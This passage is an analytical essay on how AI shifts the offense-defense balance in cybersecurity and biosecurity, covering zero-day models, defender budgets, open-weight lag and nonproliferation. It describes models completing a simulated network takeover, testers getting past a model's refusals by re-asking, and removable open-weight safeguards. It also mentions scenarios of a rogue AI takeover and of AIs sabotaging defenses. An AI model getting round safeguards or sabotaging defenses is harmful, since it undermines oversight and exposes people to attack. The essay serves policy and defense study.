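Dropping the assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently mostly helps defenders. If half of the attacker's finds duplicated the defender's, the peak of 25 zero-days would fall to 12.5. Ozment gives several reasons to expect overlap, including that people use similar tools and rush to look for a new type of flaw once somebody has described it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that highly optimized tools will overlap more than human researchers do. But an attacker can deliberately search in a different way. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, written in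 2026 after the Firefox team fixed 271 flaws that an AI model had found, observes that attackers benefit whenever people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months looking for just one. Mozilla reports finding no category of flaw that people can find and that model can't.

The next two assumptions matter more. The table compares the original model with two simple variations that are not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper. Each number is how many zero-days the attacker is expected to have after a year if the program starts with 100 flaws.

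| Effort on each side | Original model | Searchers may find the same flaw again | Same, and new code replaces each repaired flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 24 | 32 |
| 90 | 9 | 24 | 42 |
| 100 | 0 | 23 | 43 |
| 200 | 0 | 12 | 49 |
| 300 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

In the first variation, a search is equally likely to turn up any flaw, including one the searcher already knows, so the last few flaws take far more work to find than the first few. With effort $x$ on each side, the attacker's stock of zero-days is $N e^{-x/N}(1-e^{-x/N})$. It still peaks at 25, but it peaks later and then declines slowly. Even three times the effort that found every flaw in the original model leaves about five zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that diminishing returns preserve the basic pattern, but the dangerous period may last much longer than it does on their curve.

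In the second variation, programmers introduce a new flaw every time the defender removes one. The stock becomes $\frac{N}{2}(1-e^{-2x/N})$, which has no peak. It climbs toward 50 and stays there, however much more effort both sides make. The attacker keeps learning about new flaws while the defender keeps removing some that the attacker knew, and the two processes balance when the attacker knows half of the existing flaws.

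This is the most pessimistic version of constant change, because the supply of new flaws speeds up exactly as much as the search. If new flaws arrive at a fixed rate instead, doubling both sides' search speed eventually halves the attacker's stock. The key question is therefore whether AI speeds up the creation of flaws as much as their discovery. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that the number of flaws is finite only "for any fixed system", and cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it may also help them design safer products. Mozilla is confident that the flaws in Firefox are finite and that defenders can find them all, but it warns in a footnote to the same post that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, with bugs growing more complex at least as fast as the tools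 for finding them improve.

### Found but not repaired

The least realistic assumption is that flaws are repaired instantly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that as AI makes candidate flaws easy to find, the scarce resource becomes the time software maintainers have to review and release fixes. In live contests between AI systems, *Cybersecurity AI* found that defenders often blocked an exploitable input quickly, while multi-stage attacks did not reliably finish within the 15 minutes allowed. But some of the quick fixes interfered with the service they were protecting.

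*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in the PaperCut printing software. The first break-in took less than four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. These flaws were already public, so none would count as a zero-day in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula.

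Cosandal and colleagues model repair as a queue. Defenders take time to discover each new flaw, then add it to the queue for repair. Meanwhile, attackers working on a flaw attract others to it. If flaws arrive faster than defenders can repair them, the backlog grows forever. Even when defenders keep up, the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare repair capacity, which is the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

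In the paper's numerical example, attacker growth starts at 0.15, below both discovery at 0.25 and spare repair capacity at 0.20, and attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Then AI doubles both sides' capabilities. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20, but attacker growth rises to 0.55 and overtakes discovery, which reaches 0.50. The expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite, though attackers don't exploit every flaw endlessly. A few flaws go undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no limit.

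The example directly challenges offensive-then-defensive scaling, because more growth on both sides does not help defenders. With these numbers, any equal boost beyond a factor of about 1.67 puts attackers permanently ahead. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result would reverse if each boost raised defenders' discovery rate more than attacker growth. The average also stays finite in a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest in an old flaw. The safer conclusion is that the slowest step in the defense decides the outcome. Cosandal and colleagues show that, for a fixed total of discovery and repair speed, defenders do best when their discovery rate equals their spare repair capacity.

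### Which threats run out of weaknesses

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce their curve. A fully defended point must be nearly impossible to attack. Defenders must be able to defend every point fully if they spend enough. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must have gaps to exploit. And the attacker's overall success must depend on success at individual points, so that closing every gap stops the attack.

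Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two missiles out of ten will get through, or twenty out of a hundred. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors without them getting in each other's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might be able to form such a wall, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

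The conditions fit a fixed piece of software well but fit poorly when defenders can find a weakness they cannot remove. A city can list all its crowded squares and still have too few police to guard them, in which case a longer list helps attackers more than defenders. Similarly, training employees to spot deceptive emails reduces their mistakes without eliminating them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work. Attackers appear to have the advantage in biology, and whether greater effort could end it depends partly on what defenders try to cover. If defenders need a new vaccine for each pathogen, there is no fixed number to develop, because an attacker can alter the pathogen. Clean indoor air would protect against many airborne pathogens at once, much as airport screening worked against hijackers whatever their motive, and the number of buildings, though large, is finite.

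Growth in numbers is also only one kind of change. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast the invention of the dreadnought battleship with the later race to build more of them, and consider the second kind of change much easier to forecast. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defense, even though armies already had both. The model fits AI that finds more flaws of familiar types, but AI that invents a new type of attack starts a new curve and returns defenders to the early stage, where more effort helps attackers. Mozilla doubts that this will happen to Firefox, because its code was designed for people to reason about, but few targets outside software have that advantage.

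### Whether a technology has a balance at all

Garfinkel and Dafoe, like O'Keefe, treat an offense-defense balance as a property of a particular conflict. Some critics of the concept went further in 2026, arguing that technologies have no built-in balance, so inventing "defensive" ones may not make anyone safer. For instance, a country that seals its borders against invasion may also make it safer for an enemy to release a contagious disease there, because the outbreak is less likely to spread back. The critics concluded that strategy and political institutions determine whether anyone attacks, and that governments should put more of their effort into these.

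This is a strong objection to the idea that every protective technology is an improvement. But much of it concerns rival states, each of which can attack or defend and may strike first out of fear. It applies less to Wei Dai's lone attacker with a pathogen, whom no alliance or treaty will reassure.

Institutions still matter a great deal in that case, because $A$ and $D$ measure what people actually do, and a defensive tool that nobody has adopted adds nothing to $D$. Increasing $D$ alone is also difficult, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offensive AI too. Fear can increase defensive effort, which is why *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares worries about a badly upset balance to the old predictions that civilization would collapse when oil ran short. Governments can also reduce $A$ directly, by catching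 attackers or keeping the most dangerous tools away from them. That helps even against threats like the missiles, where defenders always have more gaps to close.

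## Whether defenders' larger resources give them the advantage

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic examples assume that attackers and defenders put in equal effort, but defenders as a group usually have far more resources. One argument for optimism is that both sides can use equally good AI, while defenders together have more computing power (compute), more money and lawful access to the systems they protect. On this view, more resources produce more defense, so defenders should come out ahead once AI does most of the work on both sides.

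Defenders' larger resources are a clear advantage when many of them share the same software, such as a web browser, because money anyone spends on securing it protects every user. But thousands of hospitals, water utilities and small companies each have to protect themselves, and their combined budget doesn't help the one an attacker picks.

### Security as a spending contest

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published tests in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take people an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model succeeded. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which cost $12,500. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew. Breunig (2026) concluded from this that defenders must spend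 more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will spend. The title of his article, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, refers to the system by which some cryptocurrencies reward whoever does the most computation.

If Breunig is right, rich defenders should be fairly safe and poor ones are vulnerable. Ten attempts at a takeover cost $125,000 in total and three succeeded, so each success cost about $42,000 on average, which many criminal groups could afford.

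The programmer antirez objected that finding bugs is different from mining cryptocurrency, where enough computation always succeeds. A model that examines the same code repeatedly will eventually run out of new paths to explore, and after that only a more capable model will find more bugs. His example is a flaw in OpenBSD that arises only when several small errors combine. In his own trials, weak models flagged some of the errors without identifying how they combine, so running those models for longer would not have helped. On this view, the advantage goes to whoever has the better model or gets it sooner. The British tests don't refute this, since 100 million tokens may be far too few for a model to run out of new paths.

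### What outspending the attacker buys

Suppose, though, that extra effort does keep turning up flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender makes three times the attacker's effort $A$, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula (the flaws the attacker has found, times the share the defender has missed) puts the attacker's stock of zero-days at

$$E[S] = A \times \frac{100-3A}{100}$$

until the defender has found everything. It peaks at about 8 zero-days, compared with 25 when both sides make the same effort. The peak comes at an attacker effort of about 17, and the stock reaches zero at about 33.

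A small, poorly funded defender may face the opposite ratio. Each number in the last three columns is the attacker's expected stock of zero-days.

| Attacker's effort | Defender spends three times as much | Defender spends the same | Defender spends a third as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 17 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 33 | 0.3 | 22 | 29 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | 42 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
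| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The poor defender's exposure peaks at 67 zero-days, when the attacker has found all 100 flaws and the defender has found only a third of them. The attacker then has nothing left to find, but the number of zero-days falls only as fast as the defender finds the rest.

A larger defensive budget makes the danger smaller and shorter. Compared with equal spending, a defender who spends three times as much as the attacker cuts the peak danger to a third, and the danger ends after a third as much attacker effort. The larger budget helps less against an attacker who needs only one flaw. When the defender has found 99 of the 100 flaws, there is still a one-in-three chance that the attacker knows the last one. If programmers introduce a new flaw for each one the defender removes, spending three times as much only lowers the attacker's eventual stock of flaws from 50 to 25, and it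 stays there however much both sides grow.

These figures also depend on the two sides searching independently. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a defensive AI that deals with a million weaknesses and an offensive AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker has no way in if the defensive AI finds all of that thousand too, but if each AI draws at random from a large pool, the defensive AI may well miss at least one. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, hypothesize that randomness in AI output could lead the two sides to different flaws even when defenders spend more.

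### Who has the compute and the best models

According to the research organization Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers rented abroad. No small group of attackers could come close to these totals.

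But most of this compute has nothing to do with defense. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that even the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Four of the five big owners also rent out computers, so attackers can rent them too.

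Defenders' privileged access to the best models is a more direct advantage. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI similarly allowed only approved users to get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for vulnerability research, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026. Early access can produce a lot of defensive work. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

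Defenders' head start may be short. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack that only Mythos Preview could complete in April. Kimi K3 had also completed it, though only once in ten attempts. Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, its developer cannot stop attackers from using it.

Restrictions also shut out legitimate defenders who never apply or don't qualify. A rural hospital's only computer technician, using an ordinary product that blocks most security work, may then get less help from AI than a criminal with an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical help for people who protect essential services. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* includes a projection that the world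 would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025, and OpenAI's commitment is less than half a percent of that. It could still make a large difference if it reaches organizations that currently spend almost nothing.

### Advantages that a budget doesn't show

Defenders control how their own networks are set up. They decide what to connect to the internet, and they can keep offline backups and manual controls to limit the damage from a break-in. They can also record almost all activity on their networks. Small organizations rarely have anyone to read those records, and Lohn expects reliable AI agents to help them a great deal with this.

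A company has the source code of the software it writes, while outsiders may have only the finished program. The company can also run a large AI model on its own machines and scan a gigabyte of code without having to hide. An intruder scanning the same code would have to run a model on the victim's computer or send the data out, and either could raise an alarm. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, which attackers can study on their own machines. Guo and colleagues also expect AI to get better at working out how a finished program works when its source code is unavailable.

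Defenders benefit from sharing what they find. When one company identifies a new attack technique, security products can automatically give thousands of others a way to recognize it, whereas attackers who share their methods widely risk informing defenders. Defenders can also slow down dangerous actions, for example by requiring a person's approval before anyone can delete or encrypt many files, although this reduces productivity somewhat.

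Attackers have several advantages that reduce how much protection defenders get for their money. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails and can try again. Defenders have to spend part of their budget checking that their AI's repairs don't break anything, and they have more procedures to follow. Lohn observes that an intruder can load an AI tool onto a classified network without the approvals the network's defenders would need to load theirs.

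Lohn listed nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cybersecurity and nine for a defensive one, and concluded that there was no single answer to which side AI would help. The importance of each argument depends on the target. A bank can use nearly all of the defensive advantages, while a town's water utility may record activity on its systems but have nobody to review it.

### Why the total misleads

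Suppose 100 organizations each run a different program with 100 flaws, and each has the resources to find 30 of them. Together they have thirty times the resources of an attacker who can find 100 flaws. But the attacker can concentrate on one organization's program and find all its flaws, including the 70 that the organization missed. If all the organizations used the same program and pooled their work, they could find every flaw with most of their resources left over.

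Companies that depend on the same open-source software can do something like this. Breunig points out that their combined spending may make the software more secure than anything one of them could afford to write alone, although popular software is also a more valuable target. Any flaw they miss exposes all of them at once.

Much of the economy cannot pool its defenses so easily. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organizations that rely on old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

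This neglect has been more reasonable than it looks. Skilled attackers were scarce, so most small organizations were not worth their time, and a company that loses its customers' data rarely pays for all the harm to those customers. AI weakens the protection small organizations had from being unprofitable to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small clinic takes $20,000 worth of skilled labor and brings in a $50,000 ransom one time in ten. The attack would lose $15,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,000.

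There are signs that this has begun. zkSecurity, a software auditing firm, wrote in a 2026 post that attacks on smaller projects were growing very fast and that most attackers were adapting faster than most defenders. This is only weak evidence, because the firm sells protection against such attacks and the post presents these trends as its writer's opinion.

People who want to cause mass harm rather than make a profit benefit from the same neglect. They can examine every utility in a country and choose the worst defended. Lohn notes that someone who only wants to create havoc in a region can attack its dam, power grid, police and fire department together, hoping that one attack succeeds. Defenders still have some protection because killing thousands of people would usually take more than one such success, and cutting off a whole region's water, for example, is much harder than cutting off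 one town's.

Some attacks also cost far less than the defense against them. Defenders can still succeed if they are rich enough, as they did with airport screening. If a defense costs a hundred times as much as the attack, defenders need more than a hundred times the attackers' resources and must be willing to spend them in time. But organizations that are slow to adopt defenses tend to increase their spending only after an attack on them succeeds.

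### How far layers of defense can stretch a budget

An intruder may have to get past a firewall, a password, antivirus software and a program that watches for unusual behavior. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modeled what happens to such layers if AI lets attackers make enormous numbers of attempts, each different from the others. If each of $n$ layers fails with probability $p$, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability $p^n$. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

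$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$$

Ten layers of defense that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. Each extra layer lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so 17 more layers are enough to offset a millionfold increase. This is encouraging for defenders because they can offset each multiplication of attackers' effort by adding a fixed number of layers.

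In a second version of the model, attackers can eventually break through every layer, so the layers only give defenders time to notice the intruder. If defenders detect intruders at a rate $\lambda$ and each of the $n$ layers takes a time $\tau$ to break through, one attempt succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau n}$. The product $\lambda\tau$ is the ratio of detection speed to attack speed, so speeding up both by the same factor doesn't change an attempt's chance of success, although faster attackers can make more attempts.

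When the ratio is 1, 21 layers keep the chance of a breach below 0.1% against a million attempts. If attackers then become twice as fast while detection stays the same, a breach is almost certain, and the defender needs 42 layers to get back to the original risk. Large numbers of attackers are therefore less dangerous than attackers who outpace detection. Lohn doubts AI will speed up every part of an attack. Attackers still have to wait for someone to open a deceptive email, large files take time to copy, and intruders often move slowly to avoid raising alarms.

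Lohn also considers attackers who learn from their failures and need to break each layer only once. Suppose there are 15 layers, each takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through undetected is less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million, but halving the rate makes an undetected breach nearly certain.

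The model treats the layers as independent, but real ones often are not. If one attempt in a million found a weakness that opened every layer at once, such as an administrator's password that works everywhere, a million attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, however many layers there were. Some systems also have very few layers. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, let attackers read private information directly from websites' servers. Each layer also costs money and gets in the way of people's work, so a business that has not yet adopted two-factor authentication is unlikely to install twenty layers.

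### When defenders gain new powers too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues more broadly that AI's benefits will strengthen defenders against threats far worse than hacking. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

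Buterin thinks defenders can win only if the leading AI does not control every police force and army, cannot disable everyone's defenses at once, and has not persuaded people that they need no protection. He thinks defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants capable AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power. He also prefers technologies that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves".

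Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the leader probably would be too far ahead. He thinks even a six-month lead might be decisive during very rapid progress, and he expects leading companies to absorb or crush their rivals, leaving nobody independent to build the defenses. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one of them had an AI that was on humanity's side. Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that if the best AIs were all allied against people, they could fail to produce the defensive technology or produce bad versions of it.

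Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable because an AI takeover and the physical defenses against it would both take years. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defenders would use their new powers in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Most of this dispute concerns a rogue AI that is the most powerful actor in the world. A terrorist group normally has worse AI than the governments and companies it faces, so the defenders would have the lead that worries Kokotajlo. Spreading capable AI widely, as Buterin recommends, would reduce that lead. Buterin also hopes that partial defenses will discourage an AI with a strong position to lose, but that hope would not apply to an attacker who is willing to die.

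Davidson's reassurance also fails for this kind of attack. An AI that wants to take over the world may need years to build factories and armies, which also gives defenders years to prepare. Someone who releases a pathogen needs no such buildup, but defenders would still have to install their filters in millions of buildings.

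## How fast dangerous capabilities spread and how long defenses take

The best AI models are about four to seven months ahead of the best downloadable models, at least at hacking. That is enough time for defenders to repair a piece of software, but not to replace the equipment that runs a power grid. Holding dangerous models back for longer helps, but starting early and building quickly matter far more for the slowest defenses.

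### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

AI companies spend more on each new generation of frontier models, because more computing power usually makes a model better. But matching an existing model gets cheaper over time, since chips improve and researchers learn to train with less computation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs always fell at that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six.

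Misuse depends on the falling cost of reaching a given capability, because an attack doesn't get harder when somebody trains a better model. Toner therefore separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Knowing who might build the world's most powerful AI is a frontier target, and a government can pursue it by watching a few very large computing clusters. Keeping a particular hacking skill away from criminals is a fixed-capability target, which before long would require watching anyone with eight AI chips in a basement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year or less.

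Some people reply that the frontier matters because defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have last year's. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But even if a model designs a vaccine, people still have to manufacture and administer it, which takes time.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available for such work the adaptation buffer. It begins when a dangerous capability is clearly forecast and ends when the capability is widely available. Because it begins with the forecast, it can be longer than the gap between frontier and open-weight models. If forecasters see a capability coming six months before any model has it, and open-weight models gain it six months after the first model does, defenders have 12 months.

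Toner names two ways to lengthen the buffer, and the first is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. AI companies run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with steps toward building a biological weapon. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

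The second is to delay wide release. Companies already do this when they keep their newest models private while open equivalents are still months or years away. Open-weight developers can do it too. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to finish safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 among open-weight models, so the delay lasted about two months at most.

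A simple rule connects the buffer to the danger. If $T$ is the time it takes to design, build and install a defense, and $B$ is the buffer, then

$$\text{exposure} = \max(0,\ T - B)$$

Exposure is the length of time attackers have a capability while the defense against it is incomplete. As an illustration, a software repair might take two months and an equipment replacement might take five years.

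| Situation | Exposure with a two-month repair | Exposure with a five-year replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 6-month buffer | None | 4.5 years |
| 12-month buffer | None | 4 years |
| 24-month buffer | None | 3 years |
| 12-month buffer, but defenders start only when it ends | 2 months | 5 years |

With a 12-month buffer, the repair is ready ten months early, but the replacement is four years late. Doubling the buffer would cut that four-year exposure to three years, while halving the replacement time instead would cut it to a year and a half. The last row is the most realistic for many organizations, since a buffer helps only if organizations use it, and airlines and software makers mostly acted after attacks had begun.

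The rule treats wide availability and full protection as single dates. In practice, defenders can protect the most dangerous sites first, which removes much of the risk before the last site is protected. Exposure also measures only time, so four years of exposure to an attack that hardly anyone wants to attempt may be less dangerous than four months of exposure to one that many people want to attempt.

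### How long the lead is now

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The paper compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and in attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

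AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's success at the same network attack suggests that some of the new capability spread within about four months.

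In Epoch AI's newest figure for hacking, from October 2026, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models. For general ability, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. To measure the lag on a given day, it takes the best open-weight model at that time and counts back to the last date when no closed model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months over the first five months of 2026, or six months if an open-weight model counts as catching up only when its estimated score is strictly higher than the closed model's.

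| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The real lag may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. The leading companies also don't release some of their best models, so public comparisons omit them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2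 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

These differences matter a great deal for a defense that takes six months but little for one that takes five years. They may not apply to biology, since AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

Price adds almost nothing to the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, versus about $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison.

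### Removable safeguards

The developer of a closed model can block suspicious requests and ban the people who make them, but it gives up this control when it releases the weights.

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers hardly needed to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused a few of the hacking tasks, because they got past the refusals by asking again. Some developers release weights without such safeguards, and others lose control of their weights. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet a week after the company began sharing it with researchers.

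For an attacker, then, the buffer usually ends the day a model's weights are released. If safeguards on open-weight models were hard to remove, the buffer would last until someone trained an equally capable model without them. American policy has so far focused on closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones.

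### Distillation

Developers who are behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means sending a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on its answers. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that much distillation is legitimate. Google, for example, distills its larger Gemini models into small, fast ones. But American AI companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

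A weaker model that learns a skill from a stronger one may not learn the stronger model's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House warning about lost guardrails, but that warning concerned political neutrality, not weapons.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) made much broader accusations in a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations". Moonshot AI allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

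The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and credit it with much shorter development times and lower costs. They infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but not of how far behind they would be without it. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. It supplies training data but cannot copy a whole model, and developers still have to do the rest of the training themselves. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes Z.ai's success more simply to the company being very good at its work and having developed the GLM models since 2021.

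Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the lead somewhat, but no one has shown by how much. The agencies recommend that AI companies detect suspicious accounts, quietly give them less useful answers, and share what they learn with one another. Toner warns that stricter detection would also block some honest customers. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the U.S. government's earlier plan would worry Chinese developers much. Limiting a new model to vetted users for a while is more reliable, because would-be imitators then have trouble getting its outputs at all. This delays attackers' access to both the model and models that copy its skills.

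### Nonproliferation or resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists, much as they do with uranium. In its view, attackers have the advantage in the two areas that matter most, biology and critical infrastructure. Pathogens multiply while researchers are still working on a cure. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years or even decades, sometimes because the system can never stop running or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. As a general rule, the paper recommends sharing a technology widely if it favors defense and restricting it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe.

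Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and inspect where the chips go, and the chips could shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. AI companies would protect their models' weights well enough to stop terrorists and rebellious employees, though not the best foreign spies. Companies would also build safeguards into their public models and check the identity of scientists who need fuller access. They also suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

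Some consider chips the best point of control because computing power explains so much of the difference between models, with a correlation to benchmark performance above 95%. This is a good reason to think a terrorist group will not build a frontier model, but it does not answer Toner's main objection, that inspectors would have to track ever smaller collections of chips. She expects a permanent regime of this kind to become both more intrusive and less effective. She is just as critical of open-source advocates who show that control would fail but do not address the danger that remains.

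Toner proposes using the buffer to build resilience instead. She suggests helping infrastructure operators prepare for specific attacks, building the best available models into defensive software before attackers have equally capable models, and planning how the economy would recover. Her suggestions for biology include stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Most of these measures would be useful even if the forecast were wrong.

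*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, objects to nonproliferation more strongly. Kapoor and Narayanan think it can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. For a longer delay, governments would need to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and they would need further powers each time the technology improved. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly defeat it, leaving society vulnerable if it had neglected its other defenses.

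Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years, that anyone can download them, and that defenders made them standard tools. They admit that the early internet was much less secure, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. This precedent is reassuring about hacking but not about pathogens, because those website outages didn't kill anyone and a pathogen could.

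The few extra months that Kapoor and Narayanan estimate would hardly affect a five-year project, but they could be enough to finish a quick repair before attackers have the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

They acknowledge a weakness in their plan. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together, and they think the American government has become bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone. If they are right, $T$ will be long for many defenses, and critics of nonproliferation need a way to shorten it.

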